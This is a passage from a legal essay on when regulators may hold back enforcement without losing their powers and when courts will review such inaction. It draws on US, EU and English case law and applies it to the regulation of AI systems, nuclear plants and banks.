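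The FDA also had trouble explaining why it was not banning cigarettes. Its statute required regulated products to be safe for their intended use, and the agency had found that tobacco killed more than 400,000 Americans a year. O'Connor reasoned that if the law covered cigarettes, the FDA would have to take them off the market, which Congress plainly did not want. The FDA could not claim power over cigarettes, hold a ban in reserve and impose milder rules. A regulator runs less of this risk if its statute lets officials choose between a restriction and a recall, as Article 93 of the AI Act does.

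Tobacco Control Laws' *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson* notes that Congress gave the FDA explicit authority over tobacco in 2009. The later lawsuit over the e-cigarette delay was therefore about whether the FDA had to act, not whether it had the authority to.

### New uses for old statutes

In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2014) considered the EPA's view that a building or factory could need a permit under the Clean Air Act solely because of its greenhouse gases. The Act's thresholds of 100 and 250 tons a year suit ordinary pollutants, but many small sources emit that much carbon dioxide. The EPA calculated that applications for one kind of permit would rise from about 800 to nearly 82,000 a year, and that the number of sources needing another kind would rise from fewer than 15,000 to about 6.1 million. To avoid this, the agency raised some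 thresholds as much as a thousandfold.

Justice Antonin Scalia took those numbers as proof that the EPA had misread the Act. He added that the Court is sceptical when an agency discovers "in a long-extant statute an unheralded power" over a large part of the economy. The EPA lost little in practice, because the Court let it require greenhouse gas controls at plants that already needed permits for other pollutants. According to the government, those plants produced 83 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions from stationary sources, and the additional plants the EPA wanted to regulate produced 3 per cent.

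Eight years later, in *West Virginia v. EPA*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2022) applied the same scepticism and called it the major questions doctrine. Under it, an agency that claims a power of great economic and political importance must point to "clear congressional authorization". The EPA's 2015 Clean Power Plan had based emission limits for existing power plants on moving electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar. The agency's earlier rules under the same section had based limits on what could make each plant run more cleanly. Chief Justice John Roberts quoted Frankfurter's 1941 remark about unclaimed powers and called the section a "previously little-used backwater".

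The government cited a 2005 mercury rule that let plants trade emissions. Roberts replied that the EPA had still based that rule's limit on what plants could achieve with equipment they could install. An agency therefore cannot count on a narrower use of a section to preserve a broad reading of it.

Roberts also cited the Court's ruling against a rule that would have required 84 million workers to be vaccinated against COVID-19 or tested weekly. The Court had found it "telling" that OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, had never imposed such a measure in half a century. COVID-19 did not exist for nearly all of that time, so OSHA's inaction was poor evidence of its power to respond to a pandemic, but the Court still counted it against the agency. A regulator of AI should not assume that judges will excuse decades of inaction because the technology is new.

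The Court applied similar reasoning to the president in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (edited in May and Myers, *Modern Administrative Law, 2026 Supplement*, 2026). President Trump had imposed tariffs under a 1977 emergency law that lets a president "regulate" imports. No earlier president had used the law for tariffs, and the Court called this "strong evidence" that the power did not exist. A majority joined that passage but not the part of the opinion that relied on the major questions doctrine, so judges who dislike the doctrine may still treat disuse as evidence that an agency lacks a power.

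Disuse alone did not decide any of these cases. The agencies were also stretching the words of their statutes or claiming authority on a huge scale, so it is hard to tell how much their earlier inaction hurt them. The legal scholar Jonathan Adler complains in *West Virginia v. EPA*, an article on the 2022 ruling, that Roberts gave lower courts little guidance. Lazarus (2024) objects to the doctrine itself, because American environmental law has succeeded for fifty years by giving agencies broad language to apply. Congress often writes broadly because it cannot foresee every problem, and a court that demands precise words removes much of the benefit of writing that way.

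### Unfair surprise

A court may think it unfair to penalise firms under an interpretation they had no reason to expect, even when the agency has the authority to enforce the law. American law entitles most employees to overtime pay but exempts "outside salesmen". For decades, drug companies treated the representatives who promote medicines to doctors as exempt, although doctors only prescribe the medicines and so the representatives do not strictly sell them anything. In 2009 the Department of Labor began telling courts that the representatives were not outside salesmen and should get overtime.

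The Supreme Court rejected this view in *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham* (2012). Courts then usually deferred to an agency's reading of its own ambiguous regulations. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2012), the Court refused to defer here because firms should not have to "divine the agency's interpretations in advance". The Court found it "even more important" that the Department had never brought an enforcement action over the practice or suggested that it was illegal. It then interpreted the regulations itself and sided with the employer.

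The Economic Policy Institute's *Supreme Court contorts itself to deny overtime protection to 90,000 pharmaceutical employees* attacks the decision but agrees that the Department could learn from it. If the Department had brought a few cases or issued consistent guidance over 60 years, the industry could not have claimed to be surprised.

*Christopher* denied deference to the Department's interpretation because the Department had tolerated the drug companies' practice, but it did not hold that this tolerance made the practice lawful. Every agency now receives less deference, because in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) the U.S. Supreme Court overruled the doctrine under which judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute.

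Penalties for past conduct still raise a fairness question, especially when they accumulate daily. At the maximum daily penalty under New York City's law on hiring algorithms, one violation that lasted three years could cost an employer more than $1.6 million. An employer might reasonably object if the city based that fine on a new reading of when a tool "substantially assists" a decision. The objection would be much weaker from an employer that had let an algorithm reject candidates by itself, without an audit.

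### Broken promises

Firms sometimes argue that the government has gone back on its word, which is a separate complaint from lack of notice. Estoppel, the rule that people who lead others to rely on a statement cannot later deny it, seldom binds the American government. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a former navy welder lost six months of disability payments after a navy office gave him wrong advice about how much he could earn. The Supreme Court held that the advice could not entitle him to money that Congress had not authorised. An AI company that relied only on a regulator's silence would have a weaker case because the regulator had made no statement to it.

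The EU's principle of legitimate expectations gives people more protection, but to rely on it they normally need precise, unconditional and consistent assurances from an official source. Even an explicit promise may not be enough. In *Thyssen v Commission* (1983), a steel company said that officials had promised not to fine it for exceeding its production quota. The European Court of Justice answered that no official could validly promise not to apply Community law.

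Delay can count against the Commission once it has opened a case. In *RSV v Commission* (1987), the Commission had taken 26 months to decide whether a Dutch shipbuilder could keep state aid, and the Court held that the delay had given the company reason to believe it could keep the money. If the AI Office formally investigated a provider and then did nothing for years, that provider could try the same argument, but a provider that had never heard from the Office could not. The Office's private dialogues also carry some risk, because an official who wrote that a provider's training summary was adequate might have given the kind of assurance that the principle of legitimate expectations protects.

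### Old and new laws for AI

These doctrines are a greater threat to an agency applying an old general statute to AI than to one enforcing a law written for AI. The FTC can surely use its 1914 law against a company that lies about what its chatbot can do, since it has pursued false advertising for generations. It would have much more trouble using the same law to require a licence for every advanced model. A court would ask why nobody had found such a power in more than a century, and whether Congress would have granted it in such general words.

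The FDA would be somewhere in between if it decided that general chatbots were medical devices because so many people ask them for diagnoses. The chatbots' makers would point to the years the FDA left them alone and to their enormous number of users. They might add that Congress considered medical software in 2016 and exempted some of it. But the FDA has regulated other medical software for years. When it says it will not enforce device rules against a health app, it implies that those rules could apply. With cigarettes, by contrast, it told Congress that it had no authority at all.

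Disuse is much less likely to weaken the European Commission's powers in court. EU courts have no major questions doctrine. The AI Act also expressly lets the Commission request the recall of general-purpose models, so ten years without a recall would not be evidence that it lacks the power. New York's law on hiring algorithms and California's permit rules for driverless cars are similarly specific.

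A law that names AI can still be unclear about some cases, and the AI Act is unclear about models in testing. If the Commission treated tests as exempt for a decade and then fined a company for one, the company could plausibly complain that it had no warning. As the Act ages, new AI systems may also fit poorly into definitions that legislators wrote in 2024.

### Changing policy

Agencies can answer many complaints about past leniency by explaining why they have changed their policy. O'Connor accepted in the tobacco case that an agency's first interpretation is not "carved in stone". American courts check that an agency's discretionary decisions are "reasonable and adequately explained", according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025). In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the Supreme Court held that an agency must acknowledge a change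 in policy and give good reasons for it, but need not prove the new policy better than the old one. The agency must explain itself more fully if firms have relied heavily on the old policy.

In *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016), the Supreme Court refused to defer to a Department of Labor rule that reversed a decades-old position on overtime for service advisers at car dealerships. The Department had barely explained the change, even though dealerships had relied on the old position. A regulator that has long tolerated an AI product should therefore consider what firms have spent in reliance on that tolerance, and perhaps give them time to adapt.

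But an agency cannot gain a power that the legislature never granted by explaining its decision. The FDA received more than 700,000 public submissions on its tobacco rules and explained its reasons at length, and it still lost in court.

### Waiting without losing the power

A regulator that wants to wait should say publicly that it claims the authority and why it is not yet using it. It might announce that a named section of its statute lets it order the withdrawal of AI systems that give dangerous medical advice, that it will not do so until it has a reliable test for such advice, and that it will reconsider in a year. The announcement gives firms notice and gives a later court a reason for the inaction other than lack of power.

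The statement should come early and describe the power precisely. Under *Loper Bright*, judges may still give weight to an interpretation that an agency adopted soon after the statute passed and has held consistently. A passing argument by the agency's lawyers may not be enough, as the FTC found in 1941. Using the power once in a modest case would be better evidence, if a suitable case exists.

An official who testifies to legislators that the agency has no authority over a product may also be creating evidence against a successor who wants to regulate it. Asking for a clearer law is risky too, because when agencies had tried and failed to get one, both Frankfurter and Roberts counted the failure against them. An agency that asks should say clearly that it believes it already has the power and wants only to settle any doubt.

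An announcement of this kind may weaken deterrence, since firms learn from it that they are safe for now. The regulator can limit this effect by saying that it will hold off only until a set date or until a missing test becomes available, and by reserving the right to act sooner if somebody is seriously hurt. It probably does not need to worry about an immediate lawsuit. The Congressional Research Service notes that some courts have declined to review press releases and similar publications, so a firm that disputes the agency's claim may have to wait until the agency acts on it.

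## When courts will review a decision not to enforce

A person harmed by a product that the law appears to ban may ask a court to make the regulator act. American judges usually refuse. They presume they cannot review a regulator's decision not to enforce, and they often hold that the person harmed has no right to sue over it. European judges review these decisions more readily but seldom order a particular sanction.

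### The prisoners who petitioned the FDA

By the early 1980s, several American states had adopted lethal injection. Death row prisoners in two of them, Oklahoma and Texas, petitioned the FDA, which had approved the drugs for medical use but not for executions. They argued that untrained staff would probably administer the drugs and might cause slow, painful deaths. They asked the agency to put warnings on the labels, seize the drugs from prisons and recommend prosecuting anyone who knowingly supplied them for executions.

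The FDA refused because its commissioner thought the agency's authority over executions was unclear. He added that he could decline to act even if the authority were clear, because the agency generally brought such cases only against serious dangers to public health or "a blatant scheme to defraud". An appeals court called the refusal irrational and ordered the FDA to do its duty. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), all nine Supreme Court justices sided with the FDA.

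The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 law under which people usually sue federal agencies, allows courts to review an agency's failure to act as well as its actions, but exempts decisions "committed to agency discretion by law". Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the Supreme Court, presumed that this exemption covers refusals to enforce unless Congress has indicated otherwise.

Rehnquist gave several reasons. Before pursuing a breach, an agency has to consider whether it would win, whether the case fits its policies and whether the money would do more good elsewhere. He thought agencies could judge these questions far better than courts. An agency that does nothing usually coerces nobody, and its inaction gives judges less to examine than an order would. He also compared agencies to prosecutors, whose decisions not to bring charges American courts have long declined to review.

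The prisoners pointed out that the law banned misbranded and unapproved drugs. Rehnquist called those bans "simply irrelevant" to whether the FDA had to enforce them. He looked instead at how Congress had worded the agency's enforcement powers, and found that it had left the FDA free to decide when to use them. A legislature could therefore explicitly ban an AI product and still leave the regulator free not to enforce the ban.

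### Exceptions, and Justice Marshall's objection

Congress can overcome the presumption against review by setting standards for enforcement. Rehnquist's example was a labour law under which the Secretary of Labor "shall investigate" a union member's complaint about a union election and "shall" sue if he finds probable cause. In *Dunlop v. Bachowski* (1975), the Court had let a union member challenge the Secretary's refusal to sue under that law.

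In a footnote, Rehnquist left two other situations undecided, one in which an agency refuses to act solely because it wrongly believes it has no jurisdiction, and one in which it adopts a general policy so extreme that it abdicates its responsibilities. For the second he cited *Adams v. Richardson*, a 1973 case in which an appeals court ordered federal officials to enforce civil rights law against segregated schools and colleges that were still receiving federal money. Justice William Brennan added that courts could still intervene if an agency refused to enforce its own regulation, violated someone's constitutional rights or took a bribe.

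Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed that the FDA should win, because it had given a sensible reason and the matter then affected only about 200 people. But he wanted judges to review such reasons and defer to the good ones. He objected that under Rehnquist's presumption, courts would not review refusals "no matter what factor caused the agency to stay its hand". He also rejected the comparison with prosecutors, because they deal with crimes that have already happened, while someone who asks a regulator to act against an unsafe drug or nuclear plant is trying to prevent an injury.

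Marshall thought the exceptions made the presumption hard to apply. A judge cannot tell whether an agency took a bribe or misread its jurisdiction without asking why it refused, and asking that already means reviewing the decision. In practice, the presumption works partly by requiring the plaintiff to find evidence of a bad reason before a judge will look for one, so an agency that never explains itself is hard to challenge. Marshall noted that the APA sometimes requires an agency to explain why it denied a written request, so a person who may want to sue later has reason to write to the agency first.

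### Routes around the presumption

Prisoners later won a similar case against the FDA over another execution drug. Several states had begun to import sodium thiopental, an anaesthetic, from foreign companies that had not registered with the FDA. The agency let the shipments in and called this enforcement discretion. Death row prisoners in Arizona, California and Tennessee sued in February 2011, according to the FDA.

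They won in July 2013, when the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) decided *Cook v. FDA*. Under the import law, a drug that appears to be misbranded or unapproved "shall be refused admission". RAPS's *FDA Loses Major Case Testing Its Enforcement Discretion* explains that the judges read these words as a requirement, whereas *Chaney* had concerned a choice about whether to recommend prosecution. The FDA argued that it needed discretion to relieve shortages of essential medicines. The court answered that the agency had other ways to relieve them, as the American Society of Anesthesiologists' *Appeals Court Rules Against FDA in Sodium Thiopental Importation Case* (2013) reports.

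A statute that says "shall" does not always require an agency to enforce it. The law in *Chaney* said that violators "shall be imprisoned" or fined, but Rehnquist declined to read this as an order to prosecute every violator. The import law was easier for a court to apply because it told officials what to do with each shipment. Even a clear duty may not last, since an agency can change its mind about whether the statute applies. In 2019 the Justice Department concluded that the FDA has no jurisdiction over drugs intended for executions.

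People can also petition an agency to write a new rule. In 1999 environmental groups and others asked the EPA to limit greenhouse gases from new cars, and the agency refused. The Supreme Court reviewed that refusal in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) and rejected it by five votes to four. The majority said *Chaney* did not control because refusals to make rules are less frequent, more often involve legal questions and come with a public explanation. The EPA had given policy reasons for waiting, such as the effect on foreign negotiations. The Court told it to give reasons based on the statute, which made regulation depend on whether the gases endangered public health or welfare.

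Few such challenges succeed. In *National Customs Brokers v. United States* (1989), the D.C. Circuit held that it would overturn a refusal to make rules only for a compelling reason, such as a plain legal error or a fundamental change in the facts the agency had relied on. In 2025, another appeals court still described this kind of review as "extremely limited". A petition might suit someone who wants the FDA to decide when a chatbot counts as a medical device, but it is less useful when nobody enforces an existing ban.

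Another part of the APA lets courts "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), an environmental group used it to challenge the Bureau of Land Management for letting people drive off-road vehicles on land it was considering for protection as wilderness. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the group because courts may compel only a discrete action that the law requires, and no law specifically required the Bureau to ban the vehicles.

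Few statutes require an agency to enforce the law in a particular case, so this route seldom helps against nonenforcement. *Law Enforcement as Political Question* (Price 2016) cites a 2015 case in which animal rights campaigners challenged the Department of Agriculture for not applying the Animal Welfare Act to birds for a decade, and lost. Other campaigners did better five years later by arguing that the Department had a duty to write standards for birds and had taken too long. The Department issued the standards in 2023. A duty to write a rule is discrete enough for a judge to enforce, unlike a general obligation to enforce the law.

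Plaintiffs have a better chance against a general nonenforcement policy than against a single decision. The leading case is the D.C. Circuit's *Crowley Caribbean Transport v. Peña* (1994), in which a shipping company challenged the government's refusal to act against a competitor. The court held that it could not review that decision but said it might review a general policy, because such a policy usually comes with clearer reasons, is more likely to rest on a reading of the statute and is more likely to amount to an abdication of the agency's statutory duties. This distinction helped the paediatricians who sued successfully to overturn the FDA's e-cigarette delay in 2019.

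Courts can sometimes review an agency's interpretation of a law even when they won't review its decision not to enforce that law. In *International Union v. Brock*, the D.C. Circuit refused to review the Department of Labor's decision not to enforce a law against an employer, but agreed to review the new interpretation of the law that the Department had announced in explaining its decision. The union could therefore win on the interpretation without getting the law enforced against the employer.

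A regulator can tolerate a great deal without court review if it decides one case at a time. Companies need permission from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission before they build or operate facilities for importing gas. When the owner of one such facility wanted a new pipeline to supply an emergency generator, the Commission announced that it would not stop the construction or operation while it considered the applications. The D.C. Circuit (2025) held that it could not review the Commission's decision. The FDA did something similar in May 2026 for e-cigarettes with pending applications, but its policy covers a whole class of products, so the health groups now suing it have a better argument for review.

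### Who may sue

A plaintiff who gets past *Chaney* also needs standing, which is the right to bring the dispute to a federal court. According to the Congressional Research Service, she must have suffered a concrete personal injury, be able to trace it to the government's conduct, and show that a ruling in her favour would probably remedy it. A citizen who simply wants the government to obey the law does not have standing.

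Nonenforcement makes each part of the test harder to meet. Usually a company that broke the law caused the injury, so the plaintiff has to show that the company would have behaved differently if the regulator had acted. If the company might have ignored a fine, a judge may decide that ordering the regulator to act would not have helped.

The Supreme Court made standing even harder to establish in *United States v. Texas*. The Biden administration had told immigration officers to prioritize arresting suspected terrorists, dangerous criminals and people who had recently crossed the border. Texas and Louisiana argued that federal law required many more arrests and that the policy cost them money. The Supreme Court (2023) accepted that monetary costs are an injury, but held that an injury must also be "legally and judicially cognizable", meaning of a kind that courts have traditionally remedied.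 Courts have not traditionally let one party sue because the government failed to arrest or prosecute another.

The immigration statutes told officials that they "shall" arrest certain people, so the states had the kind of wording on which the plaintiffs won *Cook*. The states still lost, and the Court did not rule on whether the policy was lawful. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's opinion left open the possibility of a different result if Congress had expressly authorised such suits, or if the government had wholly abandoned its duty to make arrests.

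A year later, in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Court unanimously held that doctors who opposed abortion lacked standing to challenge the FDA's relaxation of its rules on an abortion pill they did not prescribe. It also held that a campaign group cannot gain standing by spending money to oppose a policy. The health groups suing over the FDA's 2026 vaping policy will probably face this objection.

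People who fear enforcement can get into court more easily than people who want it. The Department of Homeland Security used to hold back from immigration raids at places of worship, but then changed its policy. In October 2026 the D.C. Circuit held that religious groups probably had standing to challenge the change because their members faced a credible threat of enforcement, according to Chagnon, Flynn and colleagues in *Bulletin of Developments in Environmental and Administrative Law*. May and Myers describe a 2025 Supreme Court ruling that made it easier for businesses to challenge the regulation of others, in a case where fuel producers complained that stricter rules for cars would reduce demand for their products. People harmed by a failure to regulate usually cannot sue, even though a company can sue over the regulation of somebody else.

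### Two lawsuits against the EEOC

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) investigates complaints of discrimination at American workplaces. On 15 September 2025 it told its offices to close every investigation that rested only on disparate impact, meaning that an employer's practice harms one group more than another even if nobody intended it. This legal theory is important for people who suspect that a hiring algorithm is biased, because they could rarely prove that anyone meant it to discriminate.

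One of the closed complaints came from Leah Cross, who had delivered packages for Amazon. She argued that its delivery quotas left no time to use a bathroom, which was harder on women, and that she lost her job for missing the quotas. Public Citizen's *Cross v. EEOC* argues that Congress requires the Commission to investigate every charge of discrimination. Her case therefore seemed to fit two of the exceptions to *Chaney*, because she was challenging a general policy that appeared to conflict with a mandatory duty.

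Judge Trevor McFadden dismissed the case on 25 November 2025 because Cross lacked standing. Bricker's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Over EEOC's Dismissal of Disparate Impact Claims* quotes his finding that she was "not the object of a Commission enforcement action". He also noted that she could still sue Amazon herself. However, she would have to do so without the evidence a federal investigation might have uncovered or the Commission's help in reaching a settlement. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Cross v. U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* shows no appeal by July 2026.

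FreeState Justice, an LGBTQ+ group in Maryland, challenged another of the Commission's policies. It alleged that the Commission had stopped processing many complaints from transgender workers and had told staff to classify them as meritless. Judge George Russell dismissed the case on 12 June 2026. He called the policy "deeply troubling" but followed McFadden's reasoning and *United States v. Texas*, HR Dive reports.

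The group's lawyers argue that, by the government's logic, the Commission could refuse to investigate any charge from a Black worker, a Catholic or a man, and no court could stop it. They appealed on 10 August, according to the National Women's Law Center's *FreeState Justice v. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission*. Brennan listed constitutional violations among the cases that *Chaney* did not settle, so the appeal may show how far courts will still apply that exception. If the ruling stands, an agency could announce that it will ignore a class of complaints and avoid review, so long as nobody has the kind of injury needed to sue.

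### How much judges should check

Scholars have criticised *Chaney* since the Court decided it in 1985. In *Reviewing Agency Inaction after Heckler v. Chaney*, Sunstein (1985) proposed several grounds on which judges could review a failure to enforce. He later objected that the courts protect companies from too much regulation but not the public from too little. Richard Pierce added that agencies respond to this imbalance, since an official who knows that only the company can sue has a reason to keep it happy.

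Many judges believe that courts should decide for themselves what a statute means and stop an agency that regulates more than the statute allows. In *Symmetry's Mandate* (2020), Daniel Walters argues that these judges should be equally willing to correct an agency that regulates less than the statute requires. His argument has become stronger since *Loper Bright* ended judges' deference to agencies' interpretations of statutes. It works best when an agency has misread the law, and helps little when the agency reads the law correctly but has too few inspectors to enforce it.

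Bressman, in *Judicial Review of Agency Inaction*, is more concerned with improper influence. A company that wants to avoid a penalty may ask a politician it has supported to press the agency to drop the case. If the agency does so, its decision may be rational for everyone involved but unrelated to the public interest. She argues that judges should make agencies explain their refusals and publish standards for enforcement, because both make favours harder to hide. She accepts that this would take up agencies' time and reduce their flexibility.

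Bressman also notes that the current law discourages openness. Courts are more willing to review a refusal if the agency has published standards that it failed to follow, so an agency can protect itself by publishing none. A regulator that explains why it is not yet using a power may preserve that power for later, but critics can then challenge the explanation.

Price doubts that judges could do much better. If a regulator cannot pursue everyone, a court has no objective way to tell whether the regulator has chosen the right cases or is even trying. A judge who ordered an agency to prosecute a company might also find it hard to stay neutral when the case came to trial. Price still thinks officials have a legal duty to enforce statutes faithfully, but one that courts can enforce only in the clearest cases.

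According to Price, those cases involve policies that in effect license prohibited conduct rather than merely set priorities. The Justice Department told companies in its letters about TikTok that they had broken no law, which looks like a licence. If the AI Office investigated the largest providers first, it would only be setting priorities. Eric Biber, whose work Price discusses, makes a similar distinction and would let courts review general policies but not decisions in single cases.

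Bressman and Price disagree mainly about single refusals to enforce. Bressman accepts that judges should not manage broad programmes, so she would probably still have ruled against the group that wanted to ban off-road vehicles. The Gujarat experiment gives Price some support, because inspectors there did better when they could ignore some violators and concentrate on others. But Bressman's demand for reasons would not have stopped them, since they could have written down which plants they suspected. The better objection to her proposal is that an agency already short of staff would have to write and defend thousands of explanations.

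General nonenforcement policies pose much less of this difficulty, because an agency adopts few of them and the reasons are usually already in writing. The case for reviewing them is strong, and standing is now a bigger obstacle to review than *Chaney*.

### European and English courts

Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union expressly allows people to sue EU institutions for failing to act. A person must first ask the institution to act, and can go to court if it has not defined its position within two months. The institution can end the claim by answering, even with a refusal, which the person must then challenge under Article 263. Under either article, she generally has to show that the decision she wanted would have been addressed to her or would have concerned her directly and individually, which is very difficult if she wants the Commission to recall someone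 else's product.

EU courts have also given the Commission wide discretion over whom to pursue. In *Star Fruit v Commission* (1989), a banana trader wanted the Commission to take France to court for breaking Community law. The Court of Justice held that private parties cannot force the Commission to bring such a case. Complainants have more rights under competition law. In *Automec v Commission* (1992), which began with a car dealer's complaint about BMW, the EU's lower court held that the Commission may set priorities and need not investigate every complaint. But the Commission must examine each complaint carefully and explain any decision not to pursue it, and courts can review that explanation.

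Competition law gives complainants formal rights that the AI Act mostly does not, and Article 93 of the Act provides only that the Commission "may" request a recall. A court would therefore probably treat a refusal to recall a model more like *Star Fruit* than *Automec*.

Most complaints about AI systems will go to national authorities, whose decisions people challenge in national courts. Data protection law is the best guide to how judges might treat these challenges, and the Court of Justice has decided two cases on it from the German state of Hesse. In *SCHUFA* (C-26/22), decided in December 2023, two people had been discharged from their debts after insolvency. A public register deleted the record of the discharge after six months, but the credit agency SCHUFA kept it for three years. The two people complained to the state's data protection authority, which sided with SCHUFA.

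The Court of Justice held that a national court must be able to review the authority's decision in full, including whether the authority was right about the law and the facts. It rejected the authority's argument that a court could check only whether the authority had handled the complaint properly and told the complainants the result. The Court also held that SCHUFA could not keep the data longer than the public register did.

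In *Land Hessen* (C-768/21), decided in September 2024, the Court held that an authority does not have to impose a fine, or use any other corrective power, if this is not necessary to remedy the breach and ensure compliance. A savings bank employee had repeatedly looked at a customer's data without permission, and the customer wanted the authority to fine the bank. The bank had disciplined the employee, who confirmed in writing that she had not copied the data or passed it on. Corrective action may be unnecessary when the organisation has already dealt with the problem. The authority has less discretion when the breach is continuing, because it must then do what is needed to end it.

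These rulings come close to what Marshall wanted in 1985. A judge can ask why the authority refused and whether its reason was lawful, but the authority keeps some choice of remedy. The rulings also show that European courts can review individual complaints without taking over enforcement, although data protection authorities complain of heavy workloads.

English judges distinguished policies from single decisions long before *Chaney*. In *R v Metropolitan Police Commissioner, ex parte Blackburn* (1968), a former member of Parliament objected to a confidential instruction that had largely stopped the London police from enforcing gambling laws against clubs. Lord Denning held that the police have wide discretion over whom to pursue, but also a duty to enforce the law. He thought a court could intervene if, for example, a chief constable ordered that nobody be prosecuted for stealing goods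 worth less than 100 pounds. The court made no order against the Commissioner, who had agreed to withdraw the instruction.

The English rule resembles the American exception for abdication, but an English claimant needs only a "sufficient interest" in the matter, which campaign groups can often show without an injury of their own. A regulator's announced policy of not enforcing a ban on an AI product would therefore be easier to challenge in England than in the United States.

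### One refusal in two courts

Suppose a call centre uses software that infers its employees' emotions from their voices, and dismisses a woman because the software rates her as hostile. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act generally bans such software at work. Suppose also that the US Congress has passed the same ban and given a federal agency the power to enforce it. The woman asks the responsible authority in the EU and the US agency to stop her former employer from using the software, and both reply that they have more urgent cases.

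An American judge would probably dismiss the worker's claim that the agency must act. Under *Chaney*, the ban would not help her, even if it clearly covered the software. If Congress had written that the agency "shall investigate" every complaint, she might overcome the presumption against review but still lose on standing, as Cross did. If the law gives her no right to sue her employer, she could argue that her position is worse than Cross's. But *United States v. Texas* rests on a tradition of courts not hearing such cases, and the lack of another remedy does not obviously change that.

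She would also have to show that winning would help her. An investigation would not give her back her job. A colleague who still works under the software would have a stronger case on this point, because a ban would stop an ongoing harm.

The agency's letter could improve her chances if it contained a legal mistake. If the agency had replied that the ban does not cover voice software, a judge who found that she had standing could review that interpretation, as in *Brock*. The agency could then accept that the ban covers the software and refuse again for lack of staff. If the letter showed that the agency had a policy of ignoring all complaints about emotion recognition, she could argue abdication, but both plaintiffs who challenged the EEOC's policies have lost so far.

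In Europe she would normally go to a national court, because national authorities supervise most such systems. If the AI Office supervised the software, she would have to sue the Commission in the EU courts, and would probably fail to show that its refusal to enforce concerned her individually.

The national court's own rules would determine whether it could hear her case. A German court, for example, would ask whether the law she relies on protects her own interests and not only the public's. A ban on reading workers' emotions fairly clearly protects workers. It is less certain that she has a right to judicial review at all. The AI Act lets her complain to the authority but, unlike the GDPR, does not expressly let her challenge the authority's answer in court. She could rely on the right to an effective remedy in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, but it is not settled how far that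 right covers complaints under the Act.

If the court heard her case, the wording of the Act would help her. Under Article 79, an authority with sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk must evaluate it, and must order the company to correct any breach it finds. The authority never evaluated the software, so the judge would have to decide whether her complaint had given it sufficient reason to do so. If it had, the judge could order the authority to reconsider, but probably would not order it to impose a fine. If the employer had already stopped using the software, the authority could cite *Land Hessen* and argue that there was nothing left to correct.

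Her best chance of a full review is probably a separate complaint to the data protection authority about the recordings of her voice, because *SCHUFA* would then apply directly. To be compensated for losing her job, she would still have to sue the employer, or perhaps the software's maker, as a job applicant has done in an American case over Workday's AI hiring tools. Law360 expected that case to help settle who is liable when such software discriminates.

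## Ways to make nonenforcement reviewable outside the courts

Someone who cannot get a judge to review a regulator's inaction may have other ways to learn the reasons for it. A legislature can require the regulator to record decisions not to enforce in writing, require it to act when a firm crosses a threshold, let auditors see its files, or give complainants a right to an answer. American regulators have used the first two with nuclear plants and banks for decades, and the weaknesses of both are now apparent.

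### Notices of enforcement discretion

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can issue a notice of enforcement discretion, a written decision not to enforce a condition of a reactor's licence for a set period. Licences limit how long a reactor can run with faulty equipment, so an operator might have 72 hours to repair an important pump before shutting the reactor down. Suppose the repair will take 80 hours. Running for another eight hours without the pump carries a small risk, but so does shutting down, which puts the plant through rapid changes of power and temperature. A notice would let the operator finish the repair without shutting down. Operators can also seek one when obeying a rule would needlessly delay a start-up or require a test that does not suit the plant's condition, according to the NRC's *More About Notices of Enforcement Discretion*.

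PolicyRisk's *NRC Renews Paperwork for Nuclear Plant Mercy Rules* explains that an operator requesting leniency must justify the safety basis for its request and assess what could go wrong. The NRC acknowledges in its guidance to operators that a plant with a notice will still be violating its licence. The NRC can still penalise the operator for any neglect that made the pump fail.

In May 1994 the NRC found that its staff were applying the policy inconsistently. It set up a review team, and its inspector general, an independent auditor inside the agency, did a separate assessment. The NRC's *Issue 180* reports that staff had generally followed the procedures and given adequate weight to public safety, but that their instructions needed to be clearer. The NRC issued new instructions in November 1995. Both teams could review the lenient decisions as a group because staff had recorded their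 reasons. The reviews do not show that the notices made plants safer.

The notices cover only a small part of what the NRC tolerates. *Cumulative Effects of Regulation*, a set of slides published by EFMR, which monitors radiation near nuclear plants in Pennsylvania, complains that the NRC accepts other breaches of its rules without any formal analysis. Requiring an agency to give written reasons for one kind of leniency may push it towards kinds that need no paperwork.

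Nuclear operators also have more reason than many AI companies to ask for a notice, because NRC inspectors work at the plants and would probably detect a breach anyway. An AI company with an incomplete risk assessment can expect the breach to go undetected for months, so it would gain little from a notice that recorded it. Notices would suit breaches that are visible from outside, such as a provider's failure to finish a training summary on time.

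### Prompt corrective action

After the savings and loan crisis, Congress limited bank regulators' discretion to delay action. The 1991 system of prompt corrective action, as GAO describes it, requires regulators to restrict a bank's activities and take further steps as its capital deteriorates. An undercapitalised bank must submit a plan to restore its capital and cannot expand freely. If its tangible equity falls to 2 per cent of its assets or less, the regulator has 90 days to put it into receivership or conservatorship.

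Even then, Congress allowed some forbearance. The regulator can take some other action if it documents why that would work better and the deposit insurer agrees. This permission lapses after another 90 days unless the regulator justifies it again.

None of this helped with Silicon Valley Bank, whose capital looked comfortable almost until it failed in March 2023. The bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. If a bank buys bonds for 100, owes its depositors 92, and the bonds fall to 85, it cannot repay everyone by selling them. But if it intends to hold the bonds until they mature, it can still report capital of 8 and cross no threshold. Once depositors leave in large numbers, the bank has to sell the bonds and report the whole loss at once.

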